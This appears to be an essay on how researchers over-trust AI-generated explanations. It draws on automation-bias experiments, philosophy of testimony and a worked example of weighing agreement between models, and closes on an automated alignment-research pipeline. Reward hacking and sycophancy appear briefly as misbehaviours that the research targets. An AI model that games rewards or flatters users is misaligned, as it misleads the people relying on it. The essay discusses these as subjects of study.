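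An invented reference can be a warning about the rest of a paper. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from just two papers, whose reference lists also had unusually many other problems. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the papers with hallucinated citations seemed to be AI-generated or made with heavy use of AI. It would be reasonable to check such a paper's equations and code with extra care, though none of these audits tested whether its methods section is more likely to be wrong. The audits also can't show how often alignment researchers would notice a wrong explanation of a method. Measuring that would take a blind test with errors planted in advance.

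## Experiments on people who follow wrong automated advice

Researchers in other fields, especially medicine, have given people automated advice they knew was wrong and counted how often people followed it. None of the participants were alignment researchers, but the results give some idea of how readily educated people accept a machine's mistakes.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a researcher reads that using K3 as a loss enforces the reverse KL and designs an experiment based on that claim. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a researcher asks a model to check a training script, gets back three small bugs and assumes the loss is fine. Most of the experiments below measure commission errors, which are easier to study because the experimenter can plant a wrong answer and see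 who follows it.

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces its history through two older reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) described people who trusted automated suggestions blindly and stopped looking for information themselves. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed clinical studies, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 6% to 11% of the time. Both reviews predate chatbots that explain their answers in fluent prose.

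### Doctors who got wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

The most direct test, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the study had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half got the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

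| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages include the three cases without errors, so they understate the effect of a wrong answer. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group averaged about 62% on the others, by either measure. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

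How much harm the errors did is less clear, because every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 62% on the altered cases, the wrong advice didn't lower their scores, and the gap between the groups is entirely the benefit that the other group got from good advice. If they would have scored 80%, the wrong advice lowered their scores by 18 points. The trial also had no untrained group, so although the training didn't make the doctors immune to wrong advice, it may have helped.

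### Longer and more fluent explanations

A wrong diagnosis with a page of reasoning might be more convincing than a wrong diagnosis alone. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The wrong diagnoses were GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's answer in different formats.

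| Format of GPT-4's answer | Average length | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
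| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher one for those with a wrong explanation.)

The two long formats were similar in length, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often when these came at the top of a list, so length alone doesn't account for the results. A list of alternatives may look as if someone has already considered the other possibilities. But GPT-4 also made more mistakes in this format, and those mistakes may have been on cases where the radiologists would have made the same mistake anyway.

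Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. Doctors who saw the reasoning still did better when the analysis controlled for whether GPT-4 was correct, so the format may have helped in some other way, perhaps by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses.

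*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. But a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the studies it found had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. Such a test would have to keep the claims the same and vary only the writing.

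People can also become more confident in an answer while checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this as a problem for scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. They told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, gave them its long answers to difficult questions and let them research the topics online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

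Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be partly because people ask more follow-ups when a question is hard, but the result gives no reason to think that a longer conversation with the same model is a good way to check its answers.

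### Why 7% is not the rate at which pathologists followed wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time after being shown an AI system's estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. A common genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells.

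In 67 of the 560 second-round assessments, the expert had moved to the AI's side of the 25% line. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The study's automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments.

But this error was possible only when the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right, which rules out many of the 560 assessments. The rate at which wrong advice changed a correct judgement is 38 divided by the number of cases that remain. With 200 such cases the rate would be 19%, and with 100 it would be 38%.

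The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, so an expert who says 23% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment did not measure how often experts change their estimates without it.

The AI's general influence is clearer. On average, the experts' final estimates gave almost as much weight to the AI's estimate as to their own earlier one. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%, crossing the 25% line. That expert hasn't fully accepted the AI's answer and may not feel that they have deferred to it at all. Estimates became more accurate overall with AI, although changes that crossed the 25% line were more often for the worse.

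### Cadets who mostly kept their own answers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found much less automation bias among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, than among 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a drawing showed a friendly or an enemy aircraft. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

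In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. These trials still include people whose first answer was already wrong and so agreed with the AI. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice misled about 11% of the cadets and 35% of the public who had started with the right answer.

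Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than they followed bad advice. This finding is doubtful because people who didn't switch their answer were counted as rejecting the advice, apparently even if they already agreed with it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it can't have left out the many trials in which the AI confirmed a cadet's first answer.

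*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) provides better evidence that people reject good advice. Its experiment tested whether concern about their image makes people use AI less. Participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate. Those in the treatment group followed it 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. An alignment researcher who distrusts every explanation from a model would similarly lose a lot of correct information.

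It isn't clear why the cadets did better than the public. They receive military training and instruction in AI, but they also took the test three years later and were much better at the task during practice. Scores for AI knowledge and experience didn't predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for each person's group.

### Effort, attitudes and the kind of error

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

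Half the participants had to supply the right number whenever they marked a statement as wrong. The extra work made them mark fewer statements as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct statements. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).

Participants who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors and were less accurate. Only 1,230 participants completed the attitude survey, and the experiment can't show that their attitude caused the mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be prone to the same problem, since they probably like AI more than most people. Alignment researchers could be an exception because they study how AI goes wrong.

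In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most doctors, whatever they thought of AI, gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

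The type of error mattered more than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. One table had a correct number that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

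The usual mistake in explanations of GRPO's KL penalty is a wrong account of what its gradient does. A researcher comparing an explanation with the paper would probably notice a wrong value for β, but this mistake can be harder to notice because every symbol in the formula may still be right.

### Learning a technical method with AI help

Researchers also use models to learn methods they have never used before. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior eye doctors had two weeks to build a machine learning program that identifies cataracts. Half could use ChatGPT-3.5. Of these, 87.5% completed the project, compared with 25.0% of the others, so even an old model helped beginners greatly.

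Two weeks later, 41.2% of the doctors who had succeeded with ChatGPT completed a new project without a language model. That figure probably means 7 out of 17 doctors, because no whole number out of the 28 who had succeeded gives that percentage. Evidently, some but fewer than half of those counted had learned enough to work alone. There is no comparable figure for doctors who had learned without AI.

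A doctor could complete a project by building a working classifier and still believe something false about why it works. The trial didn't measure whether this happened. In a survey, 42.6% of participants said they feared repeating information without understanding it.

### How far the results apply to alignment researchers

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. But in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies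 Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found conflicting results across studies on whether experts show automation bias at all.

Alignment researchers are experts in machine learning but often beginners with the method they are asking about. A researcher asking about an unfamiliar loss function may be more like the inexperienced radiologists.

A researcher has better ways to check than a radiologist, who can't run a mammogram again with different settings. The researcher can run the code or work through a small example, but whether they do probably depends on how much effort it takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to automated output more when it is harder to verify.

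The stakes in these experiments were low, since the patients were hypothetical and nobody actually fired at the aircraft. People might be more careful in real work. But a researcher with a wrong idea about a training method may get orderly results and never find out, whereas a doctor has a reason to reconsider a diagnosis when the patient gets worse. The doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had a problem similar to the researcher's. The wrong classification affected how many doses they gave, which affected the evidence they saw, and they came to believe that the drug worked better for those patients.

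Time pressure is the condition that differs most between these experiments and alignment research. When Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists only ten seconds per image, wrong advice overturned correct judgements as often as it did without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Alignment researchers usually have hours or days. The extra time helps only if they use it to check the advice independently, and the participants who researched GPT-4's answers online also had time.

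Many researchers also have no answer of their own when they ask a model to explain a method. The pathologists and cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them harder to sway. But a first answer doesn't always protect people. The students in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* could revise their answers after seeing ChatGPT's advice, and they accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations when they used it freely.

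In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied the order of work with 70 clinicians, using AI as either a first or a second opinion. According to Bokov and colleagues, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This result covers all the AI advice, most of which may have been good, so it doesn't show which order better helps people resist a wrong answer. For someone with no prior view, the rates from the pathology and West Point studies are more likely too low than too high.

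## When a researcher may believe a model's explanation

A researcher can't sensibly accept or reject everything a model says. Philosophers have long debated when it is reasonable to believe something because someone said it, a topic they call testimony. They mostly had human speakers in mind, so it helps to try their theories on a specific case.

Suppose a researcher is planning a study of reward hacking and asks a language model about a method they have never used. According to the model, the method trains five reward models and gives every answer the lowest of their five scores. It works because the five make different mistakes, so an answer that gets too high a score from one rarely gets too high a score from the rest. The explanation is clear and plausible. But the paper gives few details and has no public code, a proper test would require training five reward models, and the researcher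 has to submit a plan tonight.

### Whether the hearer needs evidence about the speaker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines testimony as a speaker asserting a declarative sentence to a hearer. The speaker may be lying, mistaken or unclear, so philosophers ask what reason the hearer has to believe the speaker.

Anti-reductionists think a hearer needs no special reason to believe a speaker. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes two versions. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so", and that this right doesn't depend on experience. Richard Foley holds that we can reasonably let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no information about their reliability.

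Reductionists think the hearer needs other evidence, such as past observations, that the speaker is reliable. The usual objection is that nobody, least of all a child, has checked enough statements to have such evidence. Goldman is not sure this is right. A young child who hears an adult talk about a furry cat can see the cat and see that the adult is looking at it. From many such cases, the child could learn that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know about.

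Goldman doesn't try to settle the dispute, because what a hearer learns about the speaker matters on either view. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded, you lose that reason.

A reductionist would tell the researcher to look for evidence that the model is usually right about methods like this one. An anti-reductionist would let the researcher believe the explanation unless there is reason to doubt it, but published tests provide such a reason, since they have found that models often get the details of methods wrong. The two views therefore have similar implications for anyone who knows about these tests, but they differ more for a newcomer who has never heard of hallucination.

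### Watching for signs of error

Fricker (1994) argues against a general right to believe speakers. One argument for such a right is that hearers usually can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, so without the right they could learn very little from others. Fricker replies that hearers can get this confirmation, and that they are gullible if they don't monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. On this view, a researcher would have to check a model's explanation for contradictions, vagueness or unjustified confidence.

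Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes from psychological research on lie detection that monitoring is about as reliable as blind trust. *Against Credibility* (2012) also argues that a monitoring requirement doesn't fit the evidence on how speakers and listeners behave. A sign of falsehood is useful only if it is more common in false statements than in true ones. If half of a model's wrong explanations sound hesitant, and so do half of its right ones, the researcher can't use hesitancy to tell them apart. Michaelian's evidence is about lies, though, and the researcher is more worried about mistakes, which may have different signs.

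People talking with an AI respond partly to signs that have little to do with its accuracy. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports an experiment in which presenting an AI as more socially intelligent made people rely on it more. The proposed explanation is that people who feel understood by an AI also come to see it as factually reliable, although the data don't establish every step of this.

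A researcher can check a model's explanation by asking the same question in several fresh sessions, as Kalai and colleagues did when they asked for a birthday. This wouldn't work with a person. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model will probably repeat a mistake it learned from many web pages.

It can also help to ask the model about the consequences of its explanation. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, ask whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. The researcher could ask the language model whether the method would still help if the five reward models were exact copies of each other. A yes would contradict its explanation, since copies make the same mistakes.

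### How scientists depend on one another

Scientists regularly believe things they haven't checked, and Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that they are right to do so. He says you can have good reasons to believe a claim if you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, none of the 99 authors would know the paper's result.

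Hardwig concludes that a layperson should usually defer to an expert, even when the layperson's objection still seems good to them. He allows exceptions, for instance if the expert is biased or dishonest. But an alignment researcher isn't a layperson in machine learning, and shouldn't drop a good objection just because a model generates an answer to it.

Hardwig's argument also requires somebody in the chain of trust to have the actual evidence, because the reason to defer to an expert is that the expert has done the necessary investigation. If the model is summarising the paper accurately, the authors have that evidence, since they ran the experiments. If the model filled a gap with a plausible guess, nobody in the chain has evidence for the guess, yet the explanation may read exactly the same.

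A researcher who can't test a method right away can still check which of the model's claims come from the paper. If the paper says to use the lowest of five scores but doesn't explain why this works, it supports the model's description of the method, but the reason the model gives may be its own addition.

Hardwig also claims that your reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. He argues that learning that an expert has evidence for a claim does not strengthen the case for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disagrees, arguing that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. Even on this view, ten researchers who learned an explanation from the same model would not have ten separate pieces of evidence for it.

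### Whether a model can testify

If testimony requires a speaker who asserts something, it may not be possible to get testimony from a language model at all. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take the idea of chatbot assertion seriously:

- Developers fine-tune chatbots to be informative, so giving information is arguably part of their function.
- Chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and pretending. People call a false sentence a hallucination when the chatbot presents it as fact, but not when it is part of a story the user asked for.
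- Chatbots can defend their claims, explain them and take them back, as listeners expect of people who assert things.

They also discuss four objections. The first three are that chatbots may not understand their own sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may be unable to track what the listener thinks. The fourth, which Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn developed, is that listeners can't properly sanction a chatbot for saying something false. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer adjusts to complaints, but it doesn't lose anything it cares about when people stop believing it. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current chatbots.

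*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) gives a different argument that chatbots can't assert things. People who assert things in the normal way respect their listeners, meaning they take the listeners' goals into account and try to get things right for them. Anyone who shows this kind of respect is owed respect in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe language models respect, so they can't respect us and therefore can't assert. Models might be more like reliable clocks, which people learn from without being told anything. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks we may owe models respect, for example because they might be conscious.

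One intermediate position treats the chatbot as a proxy, like a girl whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour and is responsible for the request. But Williams and Bayne point out that it is often unclear whose proxy a chatbot would be. The company that trained the model in our example probably never considered this method. Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they base on how children learn to assert. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are.

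In practice, whether a model's explanation counts as an assertion affects responsibility more than belief. A colleague who explains a method carelessly deserves some of the blame if the experiment fails, and has a reputation to protect. If a model is only an instrument, the researcher who relied on it can't share the blame with it. But the explanation is just as likely to be right either way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) sets aside the question of whether models have justified beliefs. It proposes basing trust on demonstrated competence, on whether people can test and refute a system's claims, and on good habits such as honesty about uncertainty. This approach seems more useful for a researcher with a plan to submit.

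### Relying on an instrument that nobody fully understands

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that treating AI systems as instruments creates a new problem. According to a widely held view, scientists have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful because they can't check all of each other's work. Trust here means more than the reliance people place on tools, because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Scientists who don't understand an instrument can still trust the designers who do. But the computations in many AI systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow fully, including the developers, so there is no such person to trust.

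One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed pattern designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. When someone puts it in a scene, image classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else it shows. The designers have a theory about why this works, but the reason isn't entirely clear.

A common response is that scientists can rely on a system they don't understand if tests show it is reliable. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek list four sources of evidence of reliability: checking and validating the results, testing whether they hold under different assumptions, the system's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

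Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the task in question, and trustworthy researchers who did the testing, but don't need anyone to understand everything the system has learned. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that requiring full transparency from AI may be too demanding, because human science also involves unavoidable uncertainty. According to Zakharova, AlphaFold's predictions can count as scientific knowledge if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

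Ortmann's argument is convincing for AlphaFold2, because laboratories can determine protein shapes by experiment and compare them with the predictions. But the argument doesn't yet help the researcher, because nobody seems to have measured how often models are right about why new training methods work. The researcher therefore can't rely on a test, or on someone who has run one. Koskinen and Ortmann would probably both tell the researcher to be cautious, but for different reasons.

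### Reliability and reasons the researcher can state

Ortmann's position is close to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Internalists instead think justification depends on reasons available to the believer. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) defends a well-known internalist theory, that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence.

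A reliabilist and an internalist could disagree about two variations on this case. First, suppose the model is right about 95% of methods like this one, but nobody has measured its accuracy. A reliabilist could say that the researcher's belief is justified, while an internalist would say that the researcher has little reason for it. Now suppose a careful test did find that the model was right 95% of the time, but this morning the developer replaced it with a worse model under the same name. An internalist could say that the belief is justified until the researcher hears about the change, while a reliabilist could say that it is not justified.

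Reliabilists also have to decide which process to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was much better at general questions about papers than at questions about configuration. One explanation can contain claims of both kinds, so a single reliability figure would be too high for some and too low for others.

Reliability that nobody has measured can't help the researcher decide what to do, so the practical standard combines the two theories and requires evidence of reliability that the researcher can state. Hila (2024) argues similarly in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people should understand the basis for a claim where they can, and otherwise consistently assess how reliable its source is. In this case, a note in the plan might read: "The paper describes the scoring rule. The explanation of why the rule works comes from a language model, and we haven't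 tested that explanation."

### Choosing between two explanations

Suppose the researcher asks a second model, and its answer gives the same scoring rule but a different reason for it. According to this answer, taking the lowest score makes the rewards smaller, so training changes the model being trained less and gives it less opportunity to learn hacks. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and their track records.

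Arguments help directly if the novice can judge the premises and whether they support the conclusion. Otherwise, Goldman suggests, the novice can watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. This evidence is even weaker with language models, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds. But the researcher knows some machine learning and can judge parts of each argument directly. For example, the researcher can work out that making the rewards smaller wouldn't have much effect if the training program rescales them afterwards, as GRPO does.

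A benchmark score is the closest thing a model has to credentials. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns that the scientific community has often taken markers of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they don't fit. Lee is writing about AI tools that evaluate research, but benchmark scores can be misused in the same way. A high score on mathematics problems shows that a model can solve them, but it may be weak evidence about whether the model will invent a reason that a paper doesn't give.

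A human expert's interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. A model is not paid, but its developer benefits if users like its answers, and training on human preferences can reward an answer for being pleasant to read. These incentives usually apply to both models being compared, so they rarely help a researcher choose between them. They might help if one of the models came from the company that invented the method.

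According to Goldman, track records are perhaps the best evidence, and a novice can sometimes check them. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether an expert's prediction was right. A researcher can likewise write down a model's explanations and compare them with the results of later experiments.

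A researcher can build up a track record for a model much more easily than for a person, because a model can answer 50 test questions in minutes and few experts would answer that many before giving advice. The researcher could test the model on methods they already know well. If it explains ten out of ten correctly, its error rate on such questions could still plausibly be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If it explains all 50 correctly, the limit falls to about 6%. Familiar methods are probably easier for the model, though, because more has been written about them, and the record may no longer apply once the developer updates the model.

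### When two models agree

Agreement is the remaining kind of evidence on Goldman's list, and the easiest to overrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher thinks the original explanation has an 80% chance of being right and shows it to another model, which endorses 90% of right explanations and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 such explanations, 800 are right, and the model endorses 720 of them. It also endorses 60 of the 200 wrong ones. Its endorsement therefore raises the chance that the explanation is right from 80% to 720 out of 780, or about 92%.

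In odds, the explanation starts at 4 to 1 in favour. A second model is three times as likely to endorse a correct explanation as an incorrect one (90% against 30%), so its endorsement raises the odds to 12 to 1. If a third model is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the second's, its endorsement raises the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%.

If the third model repeats the second one's verdict, the chance stays at 92%. Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who copies the first expert 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand such followers.

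Most real cases probably lie somewhere between copying and full independence. In this table, the third model endorses 90% of the right explanations that the second model has endorsed, and the rows differ in how often it endorses the wrong ones:

| Wrong explanations endorsed by the second model that the third also endorses | Chance of being right if the third model endorses | Chance of being right if the third model rejects |
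|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 97% | 63% |
| 70% (partly dependent) | 94% | 80% |
| 90% (no discrimination) | 92% | 92% |

The researcher already expected the third model to agree, so a rejection changes the estimate much more than an endorsement does, unless the model's verdict is uninformative.

Whether an explanation has a 92% or a 97% chance of being right can affect what the researcher should do. Suppose a wrong explanation would waste a 20-day experiment, and waiting to check it would take one day. Going ahead without checking would waste an average of 1.6 days at 92% and 0.6 days at 97%, so the researcher should wait in the first case and go ahead in the second. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the models were independent would go ahead when they should have waited. These averages also assume that someone eventually notices the explanation was wrong, and the loss could be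 much greater if nobody does.

Two models can make the same mistake without exchanging any information. Goldman points out that experts in the same field often share a source, and language models are trained on many of the same web pages and papers. If the pages repeat a mistaken account, as many do for GRPO's KL penalty, models from different companies could all reproduce it.

Each model's verdict may also be weaker evidence than in the example. If models approved explanations at the rates Ho and colleagues found for research proposals (92% of the stronger ones and 74% of the weaker), one endorsement would raise the chance that an explanation is correct from 80% to only 83%.

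According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion can be partly independent if the expert uses separate evidence, or if they examine the first expert's reasons critically and consider objections the first expert missed. The researcher could therefore give one model the paper without the explanation and ask why the scoring rule might work. This would show whether the model arrives at the same reason, although it could still be repeating something from its training.

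### Believing that a method works and understanding why

A researcher can have good grounds to believe that a method works without understanding why. Hardwig gives the example of a listener who hears from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, but has no idea what a quark is. He leaves open whether the listener knows this or only the scientific community does. Either way, the listener couldn't use the fact to design an experiment.

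Our researcher can copy the method if they believe only that taking the lowest of five scores reduces reward hacking, but understanding why it works also lets them predict when it will fail. If the first model's explanation is correct, the method depends on the reward models making different mistakes. It should then help less when all five start from the same weights and learn from the same human comparisons, because they are more likely to share flaws.

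Hila worries that reliable answers make people less inclined to work things out, so over time fewer people can judge whether an answer is well founded. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in Nature, warns of risks to scientific understanding that better technology alone is unlikely to remove. A clear explanation can make readers think they understand more than they do. They can test their understanding by closing the chat and predicting what would happen if part of the method changed.

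The researcher can still submit a plan tonight, as long as it tests the explanation instead of assuming it. They could compare five reward models trained on different data with five trained on the same data, adjusting the rewards so that their average size is the same in both groups. If the method works because the reward models make different mistakes, it should reduce reward hacking more in the group trained on different data. If it works because the rewards are smaller, the two groups should show little difference.

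## Automated alignment researchers and the errors nobody notices

A researcher who asks a model for an explanation at least reads the answer. But when AI agents do the research, one model may write an explanation, another may check it and others may build on it before any person sees it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models.

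### From the literature to a score

For each kind of misbehaviour, the project went through these stages:

1. Four literature agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Each entry gives a method's main idea, its loss, when it should help and a recipe with settings.
2. Five research agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a "mini-paper" about it. The mini-paper explains why the method should work and describes its loss and data.
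3. One reviewer model checked that the code obeyed the project's rules. Another compared the mini-paper with the code, with instructions to reject the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out an important detail.
4. The approved program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agent posted the result to a shared forum and started again, for up to 48 hours.

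The agents couldn't change a mini-paper after seeing the results, so they couldn't invent an explanation to fit those results. But a mini-paper doesn't predict a particular result, so a disappointing score wouldn't clearly contradict its explanation.

One survey entry shows how an error could get in. A research agent added it while working on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The entry combines three sources on fine-tuning a model without making it forget other skills. It recommends minimising the reverse KL between the model and a frozen copy of the original, and says this causes less forgetting than minimising the forward KL.

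An agent could follow this recipe by calculating the divergence exactly. But if it used K3 as a loss, it would repeat the GRPO mistake and penalise the forward KL instead. The penalty would still appear as "reverse KL" in the mini-paper, and a reviewer model would find a well-known estimator of the reverse KL in the code. There is no evidence of this error in the project, but all five stages would probably miss it.

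### Checks without published failure rates

Chen and colleagues don't report how often a mini-paper failed the comparison with its code, or whether they audited the literature summaries. The comparison is a sensible safeguard, but it could miss errors. The best single models in SciCoQA found fewer than half of the known discrepancies in published work, although the agents' programs are probably easier to check than a typical research repository.

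The summaries seem to affect the research. In a sycophancy test without internet access, agents with a literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, while agents without one closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs differ by more than the difference between these two figures.

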